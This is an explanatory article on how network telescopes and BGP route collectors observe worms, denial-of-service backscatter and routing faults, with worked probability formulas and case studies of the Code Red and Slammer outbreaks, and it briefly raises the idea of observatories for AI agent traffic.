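# Network telescopes and BGP route collectors: how shared observatories detect worms and routing faults, and whether they could watch AI agents

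## Internet addresses, worms and routing: the background

A network telescope is a block of unused Internet addresses whose holder records every packet that arrives there. A route collector is a server that receives copies of the messages volunteer networks use to tell one another where to send traffic. Researchers use both to study events across the whole Internet without access to the machines involved. They use telescopes mostly to study attacks and worms (self-spreading programs), and collectors mostly to study routing faults. In *Network Telescopes*, a talk for system administrators, Moore (2003) described the telescope as "a way of seeing remote security events, without being there".

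Both instruments depend on some fairly old decisions about how the Internet numbers its machines and how it moves data between them.

### Addresses and prefixes

Machines communicate over the Internet using numerical addresses. An address in version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) has 32 bits, so there are 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, possible addresses. People write an IPv4 address as four numbers from 0 to 255 separated by dots, such as 192.168.17.100. A newer version, IPv6, has 128-bit addresses, which allows far more of them.

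Internet addresses are grouped into blocks. All the addresses in a block begin with the same bits, called the block's prefix. A block is usually written as its first address, a slash, and the number of bits in the prefix. Fuller and Li (2006) explain this notation in detail in *Classless Inter-domain Routing (CIDR)*. In 172.16.0.0/16, the first 16 bits are fixed and the other 16 can take any value, so the block holds 2^16 addresses. Each additional fixed bit halves the block, so a smaller number after the slash means a larger block.

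| Prefix length | Addresses in the block | Share of all IPv4 addresses |
|---|---|---|
| /8 | 16,777,216 | 1 in 256 |
| /16 | 65,536 | 1 in 65,536 |
| /20 | 4,096 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| /24 | 256 | 1 in 16,777,216 |

A central authority allocates /8 blocks to regional registries, the registries allocate smaller blocks to Internet providers, and the providers assign parts of those to customers. Fuller and Li give a /15 as a plausible allocation for a large provider and a /21 for a small one. Block sizes are powers of two and organisations leave room to grow, so a good deal of address space has an owner but no machines on it, and telescopes use this idle space.

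### Packets, ports, TCP and UDP

Data crosses the Internet in packets, which are short pieces of data, each with a header that contains the sender's address and the destination address. Routers, the machines that pass packets from one network to the next, normally read only the destination address. This process doesn't verify the sender's address, so an attacker can write in a false one. Any reply then goes to whoever holds the false address.

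The header also carries port numbers. A port is a 16-bit number that identifies a service on the destination machine. Web servers, for example, conventionally listen on port 80. An observer who finds a packet addressed to port 80 can therefore infer that the sender was trying to reach a web server, even if no machine has ever used that address.

Most Internet services use one of two protocols on top of this basic delivery. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) provides a connection, in which data arrives complete and in order. To open one, the sender transmits a short request. The other machine replies with an acknowledgement and a request of its own, and the connection opens when the sender acknowledges that request. *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, the current standard, edited by Eddy, defines a named state for a machine that has sent its request and is waiting for the answer. If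 the address is empty, no answer comes, and the sender tries again a few times and gives up, usually without having sent any of its data.

The User Datagram Protocol (UDP) sends data without an opening exchange. *User Datagram Protocol* (Postel, 1980) gives its aim as "a minimum of protocol mechanism". The sender puts an eight-byte header in front of its data and sends the packet, which may be lost or arrive twice. The sender can wait for a reply if the application needs one, but the protocol does not require it.

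A passive recorder at an empty address therefore collects the opening request from a TCP sender and the message itself from a UDP sender.

### How a scanning worm spreads

Scanning means sending packets to many addresses to find machines that answer, or that the sender can infect. Security researchers scan, and so do criminals looking for machines to break into. A worm automates both the search and the break-in. Shannon and Moore, in *Internet Worms*, define a worm as a self-propagating, self-replicating program that exploits a vulnerability to infect remote machines without needing human intervention.

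The simplest kind of worm generates a random 32-bit number and uses it as an address. It sends a packet, or opens a connection, to the port of the service it can exploit. If a vulnerable version of that service is running there, the message triggers the flaw and the machine starts running a copy of the worm. Both copies then keep trying random addresses.

Most of these attempts fail. Suppose that 100,000 machines in the whole IPv4 space have the flaw. A random address then hits one of them about once in 43,000 tries. A copy that makes 10 tries a second needs about 72 minutes, on average, to find a victim. In the early phase, when hardly any of the vulnerable machines are yet infected, the number of copies grows exponentially. If each copy makes s tries a second and N machines are vulnerable, the doubling time, meaning the time in which the number of infected machines doubles, is

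T = ln 2 × 2^32 / (s × N) seconds.

With the numbers above, T is about 50 minutes. At 10,000 tries a second instead of 10, T is about three seconds. Growth slows later because more and more of the tries that reach a vulnerable machine reach one that already has the worm.

The number of addresses a worm can try per second is therefore very important, and it depends partly on the protocol. A worm that spreads over TCP has to open a connection before it can deliver its code. If it waits for each attempt to finish before making the next, it spends most of its time on addresses that never answer. Running many connections at once helps, up to a point. A worm small enough to fit in a single UDP packet, as Slammer was in 2003, can send itself to one address after another as fast as the machine and its connection allow. Shannon and Moore identify sending without waiting as the key insight in Slammer's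 design, and they warn that TCP worms could do the same.

A worm of this kind is as likely to probe an empty address as an occupied one. Packets sent to empty addresses infect nothing, but some of them reach the blocks that telescopes monitor.

### Autonomous systems and BGP

The Internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, such as those of Internet providers, large companies and universities. Each is called an autonomous system (AS) and has its own number. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006) gives the classic definition of an AS as a set of routers under a single technical administration. It adds that an AS presents other networks with one consistent picture of the destinations reachable through it, however it is arranged internally.

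Networks exchange routing information using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Two neighbouring routers open a TCP connection, and each sends the other the routes it is willing to share. After that they send only changes. A router sends an announcement when it can reach a given prefix, and includes the path. It sends a withdrawal to cancel an earlier announcement. A new announcement for the same prefix replaces the old one, and if the connection closes, every route learned over it lapses. Someone who has the initial list and every later change can therefore reconstruct which routes one router was sharing with its neighbour at any given moment.

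Each announcement includes a list of AS numbers called the AS path. Suppose AS64500 holds the prefix 192.0.2.0/24 and announces it to AS64501, which passes it on to AS64502. Each network adds its own number to the front of the list before passing the route to another network, so a neighbour of AS64502 receives the path 64502 64501 64500. The last number identifies the origin, the network that claims to hold the addresses. Traffic to those addresses follows the list from front to back. The list also prevents loops, because a router does not use a route whose path already contains its own network's number.

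A router often receives several routes to the same prefix and must choose one. It first applies its operator's preferences, which tend to follow commercial arrangements, since some neighbours charge for carrying traffic and others do not. If these leave a tie, it prefers a shorter AS path. The router then announces only the route it uses to its neighbours, and the operator's policy may hold back even that.

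When an address falls inside two overlapping prefixes, a router follows the route for the more specific one, which has the longer prefix and covers the smaller block. In an example from Fuller and Li, a provider announces 192.168.16.0/20, which covers a machine at 192.168.17.100, and another network announces 192.168.17.0/24, which also covers it. Routers that have both routes send the machine's traffic to the /24, even if the path to the /20 is shorter, because a router compares path lengths only between routes to the same prefix. If the /24 disappears, traffic returns to the /20.

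This has legitimate uses. A customer who changes provider can keep its old addresses because the new provider announces the customer's small block, which overrides the old provider's announcement of a larger block. In Fuller and Li's case, however, a malicious operator runs the second network and wants to intercept the traffic.

BGP itself does nothing to stop such an operator. Murphy (2006) points out in *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis* that the protocol has no way to check that a network is authorised to announce a prefix, or that the path it reports is genuine. Unless an operator has added checks from outside the protocol, a router accepts the routes its neighbours announce.

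This allows two kinds of fault. In a prefix hijack, an autonomous system announces a prefix it has no right to, by mistake or by design. In a route leak, an autonomous system passes on a route beyond its intended scope, so traffic takes an unintended path. Sriram and Montgomery (2025) say in *Border Gateway Protocol Security and Resilience*, a draft guide from the US standards institute NIST, that leaks can be malicious but mostly come from misconfiguration.

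### What the two observatories have in common

Telescopes and route collectors both work from samples. A telescope receives only the packets addressed to its block, and a collector receives only the routes that its contributors use and choose to pass on. Telescope operators have no access to the infected machines, and collector operators have no control over the routers whose messages they store. A collector forwards no traffic, so it can record a faulty route without sending anyone's data along it.

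Telescopes and route collectors both serve people other than their operators. Collectors publish their archives, but telescope data needs more care, partly because a list of machines sending out a worm is also a list of machines with a known flaw. In 2003 Shannon and Moore planned a station that would keep full packets for 24 hours, packet headers for a week and summary data indefinitely, with public access to a sanitised version.

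Telescopes and collectors differ most in how data reaches them. A telescope receives packets that almost nobody meant to send it, from worms that choose addresses at random, misconfigured machines, and attack victims replying to false sender addresses. A collector has data only because network operators have configured routers to supply it, and they can stop at any time.

If a worm chooses its targets at random, the size of a telescope's address block determines what proportion of the worm's packets it should receive, so a researcher can estimate the total from the sample. Researchers can't make a comparable estimate from a route collector, because the networks that contribute to it are not a random sample of the world's networks. However, a contributed route includes its origin and path, whereas a stray packet carries no explanation of why it was sent.

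### AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model takes actions with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, often over many steps and without a person approving each one. Agents send requests to websites and other software, and sometimes exchange messages with other agents. The companies that run agents can keep records of this activity, but outsiders have no general way to see them. Network telescopes and route collectors let outsiders observe worms and routing without relying on any single company's records. Could similar observatories watch traffic among AI agents?

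## How a network telescope works

The operator of a network telescope counts the packets that arrive and uses elementary probability to estimate how many packets the senders sent in total. Moore set out the formulas with Colleen Shannon, Geoffrey Voelker and Stefan Savage in a 2004 technical report, and more recent studies still use them.

### From one random packet to a waiting time

Suppose an infected machine picks one of the 2^32 IPv4 addresses at random and sends a packet there. A telescope covering a /x block holds 2^(32−x) of those addresses, so the packet lands in it with probability

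p = 2^(32−x) / 2^32 = 2^−x.

The observed fraction, p, is the share of all possible target addresses that the telescope monitors. For a /8 telescope in IPv4, p is 1/256. If a sender chooses from some other set of addresses, p is the share of that set inside the telescope.

The packet misses with probability 1 − p. Now let the machine send r packets a second for T seconds, choosing each address without regard to the earlier ones. All rT packets miss with probability (1 − p)^(rT), so the chance that at least one arrives is

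P = 1 − (1 − p)^(rT).

Let m be the average number of packets the machine sends up to and including the first one that reaches the telescope. It must send at least one, and with probability 1 − p that packet misses, leaving an average of m more to send. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. At r packets a second, the mean wait for the first arrival is 1/(rp) seconds.

Moore and his co-authors work this through for a machine making 10 probes a second, roughly the rate of the Code Red worm of 2001. A /8 receives its first packet after 256/10 = 25.6 seconds on average. The average is a weak guide, though, because the waits vary about as much as the mean itself. The chance that a packet has arrived by 25.6 seconds is only 63.2%, and an operator who wants to be 99.999% sure has to allow 4.9 minutes. Smaller telescopes take much longer:

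| Telescope | Mean wait | 50% chance of a packet by | 95% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| /8 | 25.6 seconds | 17.7 seconds | 1.3 minutes |
| /14 | 27.3 minutes | 18.9 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| /16 | 1.82 hours | 1.26 hours | 5.5 hours |
| /19 | 14.6 hours | 10.1 hours | 1.8 days |
| /24 | 19.4 days | 13.5 days | 58.2 days |

A telescope consisting of a single address would wait more than 13 years on average.

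CAIDA, the research group at the University of California San Diego that runs the best-known telescope, writes in *The UCSD Network Telescope* that the instrument generally detects a newly infected machine within 30 seconds if the machine sends 10 packets a second. By the formula, the chance of detection in that time is 69% for a full /8. The telescope has since shrunk to 10.9 million addresses, or 0.254% of IPv4, according to *Through a Smaller Lens* (Degen, Kempen and colleagues, 2026). At that size the chance is about 53% and the mean wait is 39 seconds.

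All of this concerns one machine sending steadily. In an outbreak the senders multiply, so the first packet from any of them comes sooner.

### From packets received to packets sent

If a machine sends N packets, the telescope receives Np of them on average. An operator who has received n packets can therefore estimate the total as

N ≈ n/p.

For a /8 this means multiplying by 256. Dividing the result by the length of the observation gives the sending rate.

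The number of packets received, n, varies around Np by chance, with a standard deviation close to √(Np). The relative error of the estimate is about 1/√n, or 50% after four packets, 10% after 100 and 1% after 10,000. Strictly, estimating N from n also requires knowing beforehand how common events of each size are, which nobody does. Moore's 2004 report uses n/p as an approximation for large telescopes and large counts, where this missing information matters little.

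The rate formula can be tested on real traffic from Crackonosh, a botnet (a set of infected machines under common control) that spreads in pirated software and probes random IPv4 addresses. An analyst at the security firm Avast took the program apart and found that it sends about 10 probes a second. *Hunting in the Dark* (2025) applied the formula to machines from which a large telescope had received packets throughout a day. Their daily packet counts clustered around 1,370 and 2,508, which correspond to 12.4 and 22.7 probes a second. The study suggests that the higher figure comes from pairs of infected machines behind one home router, sharing a public address. The lower figure is about a quarter too high, but still fairly close for an estimate made without any access to the machines. Part of the excess may come from the selection, since a machine that sends faster is more likely to appear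 in every interval of the day.

To estimate how many machines are sending, an operator counts distinct source addresses, because a thousand machines making 10 probes a second produce the same traffic at the telescope as a hundred making 100. A small telescope misses many of the slower senders. At Code Red's rate, a /16 receives probes from fewer than 43% of the infected machines in an hour, and a /14 from 89%. If the sending rate is known, the operator can correct for this by dividing the number of addresses counted by the chance of receiving a probe from any one machine in that time. About 4,200 source addresses on a /16 in an hour would then suggest some 10,000 infected machines.

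The same effect gives small blocks more distinct sources per address. Degen and colleagues compared blocks within the telescope of Merit, a US network operator, in April 2025. Counting each source once per block, they found a median of 28.5 distinct sources per address per hour in a /24 and 1.2 in a /16. A larger block receives proportionately more packets, but many come from sources it has already counted.

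### How many packets are enough

One packet is poor evidence of anything. Somebody may have mistyped an address, or a fault may have corrupted a header. Operators therefore set a threshold of k packets before they treat a source as significant. If a source sends N packets, the chance that at least k arrive is

P(at least k) = 1 − Σ C(N, y) p^y (1 − p)^(N−y), summed over y from 0 to k − 1.

Each term in the sum is the chance that exactly y packets arrive, and C(N, y) is the number of ways to choose those y packets from N.

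The 2004 report's example is a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a machine so much traffic that it can't serve its legitimate users. The attack sends 500 packets a second for one minute, or 30,000 in total. (The report's formula gives the rate as 1,000, which must be a misprint, since the product it prints is 30,000.) A /8 should receive about 117 of the resulting packets, and has a 95.2% chance of receiving at least 100. A /16 should receive less than half a packet, and has a 36.7% chance of receiving even one. If the attack lasts five minutes, that chance rises to 89.9%, but the /16 should still receive only two or three packets on average, too few for an operator to work out the size of the attack.

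Real attacks vary enormously in size, which helps small telescopes. In his 2003 talk, Moore gave weekly attack counts from a /8 and a /16 for the same three weeks of February 2001. The /8 recorded 4,173, 3,878 and 4,754 attacks, and the /16 recorded 126, 193 and 241. The /16 had 0.4% as many addresses as the /8 but detected 3% to 5% as many attacks, because the largest attacks generate enough packets to reach even a small block.

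A detection threshold that suits one telescope may be useless on another. In *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026) examined a rule from Zeek, a widely used intrusion detection program, that flags any source contacting 25 or more addresses on one port within five minutes. A scanner sending 100,000 random probes a second would deliver about 226,000 packets to the San Diego telescope in 15 minutes, but only about seven to the 336 scattered addresses the team had rented from cloud companies. They kept the threshold at 25 for San Diego and chose 15 for a /16 telescope and 10 for the cloud addresses. Even with a threshold of 10, the cloud addresses would usually fail to flag that scanner.

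### Backscatter

Telescopes also record attacks on other people's machines. Routers don't verify the sender's address, so many attackers put a new random one on each packet they send. The victim can't tell these packets from genuine requests, so it replies to the forged addresses. It answers a request to open a TCP connection with an acknowledgement or a refusal, and a UDP packet to a closed port with an error message. Because the forged addresses are random, the replies scatter across the whole address space, and a telescope receives a fraction p of them.

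Researchers call these replies backscatter. *Quantitative Network Security Analysis* (Moore, Voelker and Savage, 2002) credits the word to Vern Paxson, who found the effect independently when an attacker's random choice of false addresses happened to disrupt another service. The source address on a backscatter packet is the victim's, so the telescope identifies the victim but not the attacker.

The formulas carry over with the victim's replies in place of a worm's probes. If backscatter from a victim arrives at R′ packets a second, the attack rate R satisfies

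R ≥ R′/p.

The formula gives only a lower bound because some attack packets never produce a reply that reaches the telescope. An overloaded victim drops requests, firewalls limit replies, and some kinds of packet draw no reply. During an attack on the software company SCO, the telescope estimate peaked at 50,000 packets a second, while monitors at the company's Internet provider recorded considerably more.

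Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2006), in *Inferring Internet Denial-of-Service Activity*, applied the method to 22 recordings from a /8, each about a week or longer, made between February 2001 and February 2004. They kept only the kinds of packets that victims send in reply, and removed apparent duplicates and scans that use reply-type packets. They found more than 68,000 attacks on more than 34,000 victims. Backscatter from one victim arrived at about 10 packets a second for most of a week, which implies an attack of roughly 2,500 packets a second. At noon each day except Tuesday, it rose to between 400 and 625 packets a second for an hour, implying an attack of 100,000 to 160,000. The regular timing suggests that a script was running the attack.

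Some of these packets could be scans, or a quirk of one network. Moore reported two checks in his talk. The team repeated the experiment on three /16 blocks that Paxson monitored separately, and 98% of what they found there also appeared in the larger data set. They also matched some of the attacks they had recorded with ones that a security company, Asta Networks, had detected on a large backbone network. These checks show that the recorded attacks were mostly real, but they don't measure how many attacks the telescope missed. It misses every attack in which the senders use their true addresses.

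### Start and end times

A machine starts scanning some time before its first probe reaches the telescope and stops some time after its last one does. If it sends 10 probes a second and the telescope covers a /8, the delay at the start averages 25.6 seconds, and an operator can be 99% sure that it is under two minutes. The delay at the end has the same distribution, because each probe has the same chance of reaching the telescope whatever came before it.

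On average, a /8 telescope records a long event as about 51 seconds shorter than it was, and a /16 records it as about 3.6 hours shorter. Moore's 2004 report compares the finer detail of time from a larger block of addresses to the finer detail of position that a larger aperture gives in astronomy.

### Grouping packets into events

A telescope records individual packets, and an analyst has to decide which of them belong to the same attack or infection. Two packets from one victim a second apart almost certainly belong together, but two packets a week apart with nothing between them probably don't. Analysts usually apply a timeout, so if a source sends nothing for longer than a fixed period, its next packet starts a new event.

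A long timeout merges separate attacks into one, and a short timeout splits one attack into several. Gaps also occur by chance, and the longest gap in a long event is much longer than the average one. For an event of N packets, each with probability p of reaching the telescope, the longest run of consecutive misses is about ln(Np)/p packets. If a machine sends 10 packets a second for a week, the packets that reach a /8 telescope are 25.6 seconds apart on average, but the formula gives a longest gap of a little over four minutes. At 5 packets a second, the longest gap is about eight minutes. On a /16, the machine sending 10 packets a second would appear silent for about eight hours.

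Moore and colleagues chose a five-minute timeout for their /8 and counted a group of packets as an attack only if it had more than 25 packets, lasted more than 60 seconds, and exceeded half a packet a second in its busiest minute, which corresponds to an attack of about 128 packets a second. They noted that any attack above 0.85 packets a second should satisfy the timeout. That is right for the average gap between packets, but an attack lasting a whole week would need about 8.4 packets a second to avoid being split by its longest gap. The difference matters for worms, since Code Red's machines sent between 5 and 10 packets a second, but hardly matters for flooding attacks, which usually run much faster.

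With the same timeout on a /16, random gaps between packets would be expected to split any week-long event slower than about 2,150 packets a second, and many real attacks are slower than that. Raising the timeout to an hour lowers the limit to 127 packets a second.

### One large telescope or several small ones

If senders choose addresses uniformly at random, it doesn't matter where the monitored addresses are. Abu Rajab, Monrose and Terzis (2005), in *On the Effectiveness of Distributed Worm Monitoring*, calculate the chance of detection from the total number of monitored addresses alone. Sixteen /20 blocks on different continents therefore perform as well as one /16. Scattering also can't make up for having too few addresses. In April 2025, the 336 cloud addresses monitored by Kempen and colleagues recorded backscatter from 109 victims, while a Dutch /16 recorded it from about 19,500.

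A telescope's position matters when a worm prefers nearby targets. Abu Rajab and colleagues modelled a worm that behaves like Nimda, an early example. Each infected machine sends half of its probes to its own /16, a quarter to its own /8 and a quarter to random addresses. A machine sends 10 probes per time step, and the detection time is the number of steps until the telescope is 99.99% likely to have received one. A telescope covering a single /8 needs 940 steps, about four times as many as for a worm that scans uniformly, because it receives almost only the random quarter of the probes. A telescope with the same number of addresses, divided into 512 blocks of size /17 and spread at random, needs 230 steps.

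The gain is probably smaller than that for most machines, because the model averages over all possible positions and only about one /16 in 128 would contain a monitor. For a machine in any other /16, the half of its probes that stay inside its own /16 could never reach a monitor. The same formula then gives about 470 steps, which is still half the time for the single /8.

Choosing where to put the monitors helps much more. The team used intrusion logs volunteered by over 1,600 networks to find the /16 blocks with the most machines making suspicious connections. Placing four /24 monitors in each of the 512 most populated blocks cut detection time to 300 steps, compared with 7,544 for the same number of monitors placed at random. The 512 blocks belonged to only 130 autonomous systems, so a fairly small number of organisations would need to cooperate.

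The 2004 report lists other advantages of distribution. Several sites can share the load at the peak of an outbreak, and comparing them can expose a bias in how a worm chooses targets. Distribution also has drawbacks. The sites need synchronised clocks and a quick way to combine their data. Each site also connects differently to the rest of the Internet, so differences between sites may reflect the network and not the worm. The report also describes a transit telescope, which monitors traffic to many unused blocks as it crosses a large provider's network. This could cover many addresses from one place, but it misses the unknown share of traffic that takes other routes. The report concludes that such an instrument could detect an event but not measure it in detail.

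### The assumptions

Every estimate above assumes that senders choose targets uniformly at random. A worm's author may exclude part of the address space, favour some regions, or write a faulty random number generator. If a machine sends 10 packets a second to only half of all addresses, a telescope in that half receives twice the expected number and its operator estimates 20 a second, while a telescope in the other half receives nothing. The operator generally can't tell how large the bias is without examining the worm's code, because a slow scan of a small space looks identical to a proportionally faster scan of the whole space.

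The formulas for time also assume that the machine sends packets at a steady rate. Bursts don't change the chance of receiving at least one packet, which depends only on how many packets the machine sends in total, but they do affect any conversion from packets to seconds. For example, the two-minute bound on the start of an event fails if the machine began slowly and sped up.

The sender must also choose each address independently of the others, which it can fail to do even if it covers every address equally. A machine that stepped through the IPv4 addresses in order at 10 a second would take 13.6 years to finish. A /8 telescope would receive every packet the machine sent for 19 days, during which the estimate would be 256 times too high, and would receive nothing for the rest of the time.

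Comparing two telescopes of different sizes partly checks whether forged addresses are random. If they are, the backscatter each telescope receives from a victim should be in proportion to the telescope's size. When Degen and colleagues compared the San Diego and Merit telescopes this way, most attacks came close to the expected ratio. The main exception was a group of 105 victims in a single /24 belonging to an Argentinian game-hosting company, whose replies reached Merit more often than its size would predict. The attacker's random number generator may have favoured Merit's addresses.

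## Code Red and Slammer as the monitors recorded them

Code Red spread over TCP in July 2001, and Slammer spread over UDP in January 2003. Both worms were meant to pick targets at random, which is the case the telescope formulas cover. Those formulas estimate the number of probes or infected machines at one moment. Researchers combine them with a growth model to work out how fast an outbreak is growing, and so how long anyone has to respond.

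### The growth model

Staniford (2001) proposed such a model in *Code-Red: An analytic model of its spread*, which he posted to a security mailing list less than eight hours after the worm stopped spreading in its main outbreak. He warned readers that it was "late night, hasty math". Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) derived the model in full in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*.

Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and a the share of them that the worm has infected. Let K be the number of victims one infected machine finds per unit of time at the very start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still free of the worm. Later on, only a fraction 1 − a of the vulnerable machines it reaches are new victims, so it infects K(1 − a) per unit of time. There are Na infected machines, and in a short time dt they together infect

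N da = (Na) K(1 − a) dt,

which gives

da/dt = K a(1 − a).

The solution is the logistic curve,

a = e^(K(t−T)) / (1 + e^(K(t−T))),

where T is the moment when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. While a is small, 1 − a is close to 1 and the infected share grows exponentially. The doubling time is then ln 2/K, or equivalently K = ln 2 / doubling time. Growth in absolute numbers is fastest at time T and slows afterwards.

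If each infected machine sends r probes a second to random IPv4 addresses, and N machines are vulnerable, then K = rN/2^32 per second. Doubling the number of vulnerable machines therefore speeds up the worm's spread as much as doubling the probe rate.

The model assumes that N is fixed, although people patch machines and switch them off during an outbreak. It also assumes that every infected machine has the same K, whatever its processor or connection, and stays infected. Code Red and Slammer each violated some of these assumptions.

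Researchers can compare a monitor's data with the model by counting incoming probes or distinct sources. Staniford and colleagues preferred counting probes. Each infected machine has a fixed chance of probing the monitored block in any given second, so the rate of incoming probes closely follows the number of infected machines. The count of distinct sources lags because each machine takes time to reach the block for the first time.

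### Code Red's first version

Code Red exploited a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. The security company eEye published the flaw on 18 June 2001, Microsoft released a patch eight days later, and the worm appeared on 12 July. The worm picked addresses to attack with a random number generator, but its author mistakenly gave every copy the same starting value, or seed, so all the copies tried the same addresses in the same order. The worm spread slowly because most of the machines it reached were already infected or immune.

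The mistake made the worm easy to study. *Code-Red: a case study on the spread and victims of an Internet worm* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2002) reports that infected machines probed the same 23 addresses in the /8 telescope at the University of California San Diego. The team rewrote the worm's number generator from a disassembled copy, ran it, and got the same 23 addresses. All of them came early in the sequence, so a newly infected machine would probe them within its first 15 minutes. The team could then distinguish the worm from ordinary scans for web servers, which came from 100 to 600 sources every two hours.

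The researchers also used the list to trace the worm close to its origin. The first three machines to probe the telescope had addresses that did not appear anywhere in the worm's sequence, so no copy of the worm could have found them. The researchers believe that whoever released the worm broke into these machines and started it there. The machines appeared to be in Cambridge, Massachusetts; Atlanta; and Foshan, China. Their locations don't identify the attacker, who could have broken into machines anywhere.

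### The outbreak of 19 July

At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July a second version began to spread. It was almost identical to the first, but each copy used a different seed and so tried different addresses. The worm's code made it stop spreading at midnight UTC and start attacking the White House website. In those 14 hours, it infected more than 359,000 machines.

The researchers combined three records to arrive at that number. The best came from the packet monitor on the San Diego /8, which stored the header of every packet. At 16:30 UTC, however, the campus installed a filter on a router upstream of the monitor to relieve congestion caused by the worm, and the filter cut the monitor off. The router still produced sampled flow records, which summarize a selection of the traffic, and the researchers used these for the rest of the day. The third record came from two /16 networks at Lawrence Berkeley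 National Laboratory, where Vern Paxson collected probes with Bro, the intrusion detection program now called Zeek.

Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, plotted the three records separately. The count of infected machines rises fastest in the /8 monitor's data. It rises more slowly in the flow records, because the router sampled the traffic and some of its reports got lost on the way to storage, and at Berkeley, where the monitored space was much smaller. At 10 probes a second, an infected machine takes about 55 minutes on average to reach either of two /16 blocks, but less than half a minute to reach a /8. During Code Red's growth, the number of infected machines more than doubled in 55 minutes.

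The team counted an address as infected if it sent connection requests to port 80 on at least two unused addresses, which gave a total of 359,104. This rule removes most of the packets from flooding attacks, in which the same forged source rarely appears twice. New infections peaked at more than 2,000 a minute, but nobody knows how long that rate lasted, because the peak came at about the time the filter was installed. A later spike of 7,700 in one minute is spurious, because the flow data had a gap from 16:51 to 17:21 and every machine infected during the gap appeared at once when the records resumed.

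### How fast Code Red grew

Staniford and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to hourly counts of port 80 probes at the Chemical Abstracts Service, which indexes chemistry research. The best fit had K = 1.8 per hour, meaning that an infected machine found about 1.8 victims in its first hour. In that fit, half of the vulnerable machines had the worm by about 16:54 UTC. The number of copies stopped rising a few hours before the worm shut itself off, so it had already found most of the machines it would find.

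With K = 1.8 per hour, the doubling time is ln 2/1.8 hours, or 23 minutes. Later papers usually quote 37 minutes, including the main study of Slammer, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). The two figures can be reconciled if 37 minutes is really 1/K, the time in which the infected population grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). K would then be about 1.6 per hour, which is close to the fitted value.

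The start time allows a rough check on the doubling time. If the worm began on one machine at 10:00 and K was 1.8, it would have reached half of 359,000 machines after ln(359,000)/1.8 = 7.1 hours, at 17:06, which is within 15 minutes of the fitted time. If the number had doubled only every 37 minutes, the worm would have reached that point after 21:00, unless it started on more than a hundred machines at once. The doubling time was therefore probably closer to 23 minutes.

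Estimates of the probing rate also vary. The Code Red study reports about 11 probes a second from each infected machine, while a later study of Slammer uses about six scans a second for Code Red. Some of the difference may come from repeated probes, because a machine resends an opening request that gets no answer.

### Code Red's victims

About 44% of the infected addresses on 19 July were in the United States, 11% in South Korea and 5% in China. Although the worm attacked web server software, most of its victims were not web servers. Moore and colleagues looked up the registered names of infected machines active in early August and sorted them by words such as "dialup" or "dsl". About 12% were on home broadband connections and 9% on dial-up lines, but only 0.5% looked like web servers. More than half had no registered name, so these shares are rough.

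The times at which the infected machines were active gave better evidence. The number of active sources rose and fell every day in a pattern that the team couldn't at first explain. They then estimated each machine's time zone from its location and plotted the counts by local time. In each zone the number rose sharply at around 8 in the morning and dropped in the afternoon and evening, with smaller totals at weekends. Working web servers usually stay on overnight, and the researchers suspect that many of these machines were office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server.

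Counting addresses over many days exaggerated the size of the epidemic. Between 2 and 16 August the telescope received the worm from about two million addresses, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten minutes. Many networks assign a new address each time a machine connects, so one infected machine can appear under several addresses. To test this explanation, the researchers took each small block of addresses and compared the total number that had ever sent the worm with the most that had been active in any two hours. In many blocks the total was far higher, sometimes fifteen times as high. They concluded that the number of addresses is not an accurate measure of a worm's spread over periods longer than 24 hours.

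Routers that let many machines share one public address cause the opposite error, an undercount. The team hoped to detect such sharing from unusually high probe rates, but infected machines varied so much in load and connection speed that only the most extreme cases stood out.

An unrelated worm, named Code Red II by its author, appeared on 4 August and exploited the same flaw. The San Diego telescope recorded no change. Code Red II sent only one probe in eight to a completely random address and the rest to addresses near the infected machine, but it ran more probing threads, so about as many of its packets reached the /8 as Code Red's. The telescope stored only packet headers, and the two worms' opening requests looked alike, so the researchers couldn't tell which worm had infected a given machine.

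### Patching and the return on 1 August

Code Red was due to start spreading again on 1 August, and machines with wrong clocks had kept spreading it until then. Shannon and Moore call this the best-case scenario for a human response, because people knew the flaw, the patch and the date, and national news had covered all three.

To measure patching, the Code Red team tested 10,000 addresses chosen at random from the original 359,000 every day from 24 July to 28 August. The patched share rose by only about 1.5% a day in the week before 1 August, then went from 32% to 64% after the worm returned. By 14 August it was about 66% in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States, but 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. The study attributes part of this gap to poor communication of warnings outside English-speaking countries.

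Three measurements from the second outbreak imply different numbers of remaining vulnerable machines. The monitors recorded about 275,000 infected addresses by midnight on 1 August, 77% of the July figure. The survey suggests that about 68% of the testable machines were still unpatched. Staniford and colleagues fitted a K of 0.7 per hour, down from 1.8, and inferred that slightly less than 40% of the vulnerable systems remained. K would also fall if filters blocked some probes or infected machines probed more slowly, so their estimate is probably too low.

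### Slammer in a single packet

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software and a related desktop product. Microsoft had released a patch the previous summer.

Slammer was 376 bytes, or 404 bytes as a UDP packet with headers, about a tenth of the size of Code Red. Code Red ran about 100 parallel threads, each waiting on its own TCP connection. Together they made six scans a second, so each thread spent about 17 seconds per address. Moore and colleagues call a worm that is slowed by this kind of waiting latency-limited.

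Slammer did not have to wait for replies, so the researchers call it bandwidth-limited. A connection of 100 megabits a second can carry about 31,000 of Slammer's 404-byte packets a second. The fastest machine they observed sent 26,000 a second, and the average during early growth was about 4,000.

Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, their first analysis, that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) in the first minute. (Sapphire is another name for Slammer.) After about three minutes, infected machines were sending more than 55 million scans a second in total, or about 730 for each of 75,000 machines. This was less than a fifth of the early average per machine. By then the copies were competing for the same connections, and some networks had failed under the load.

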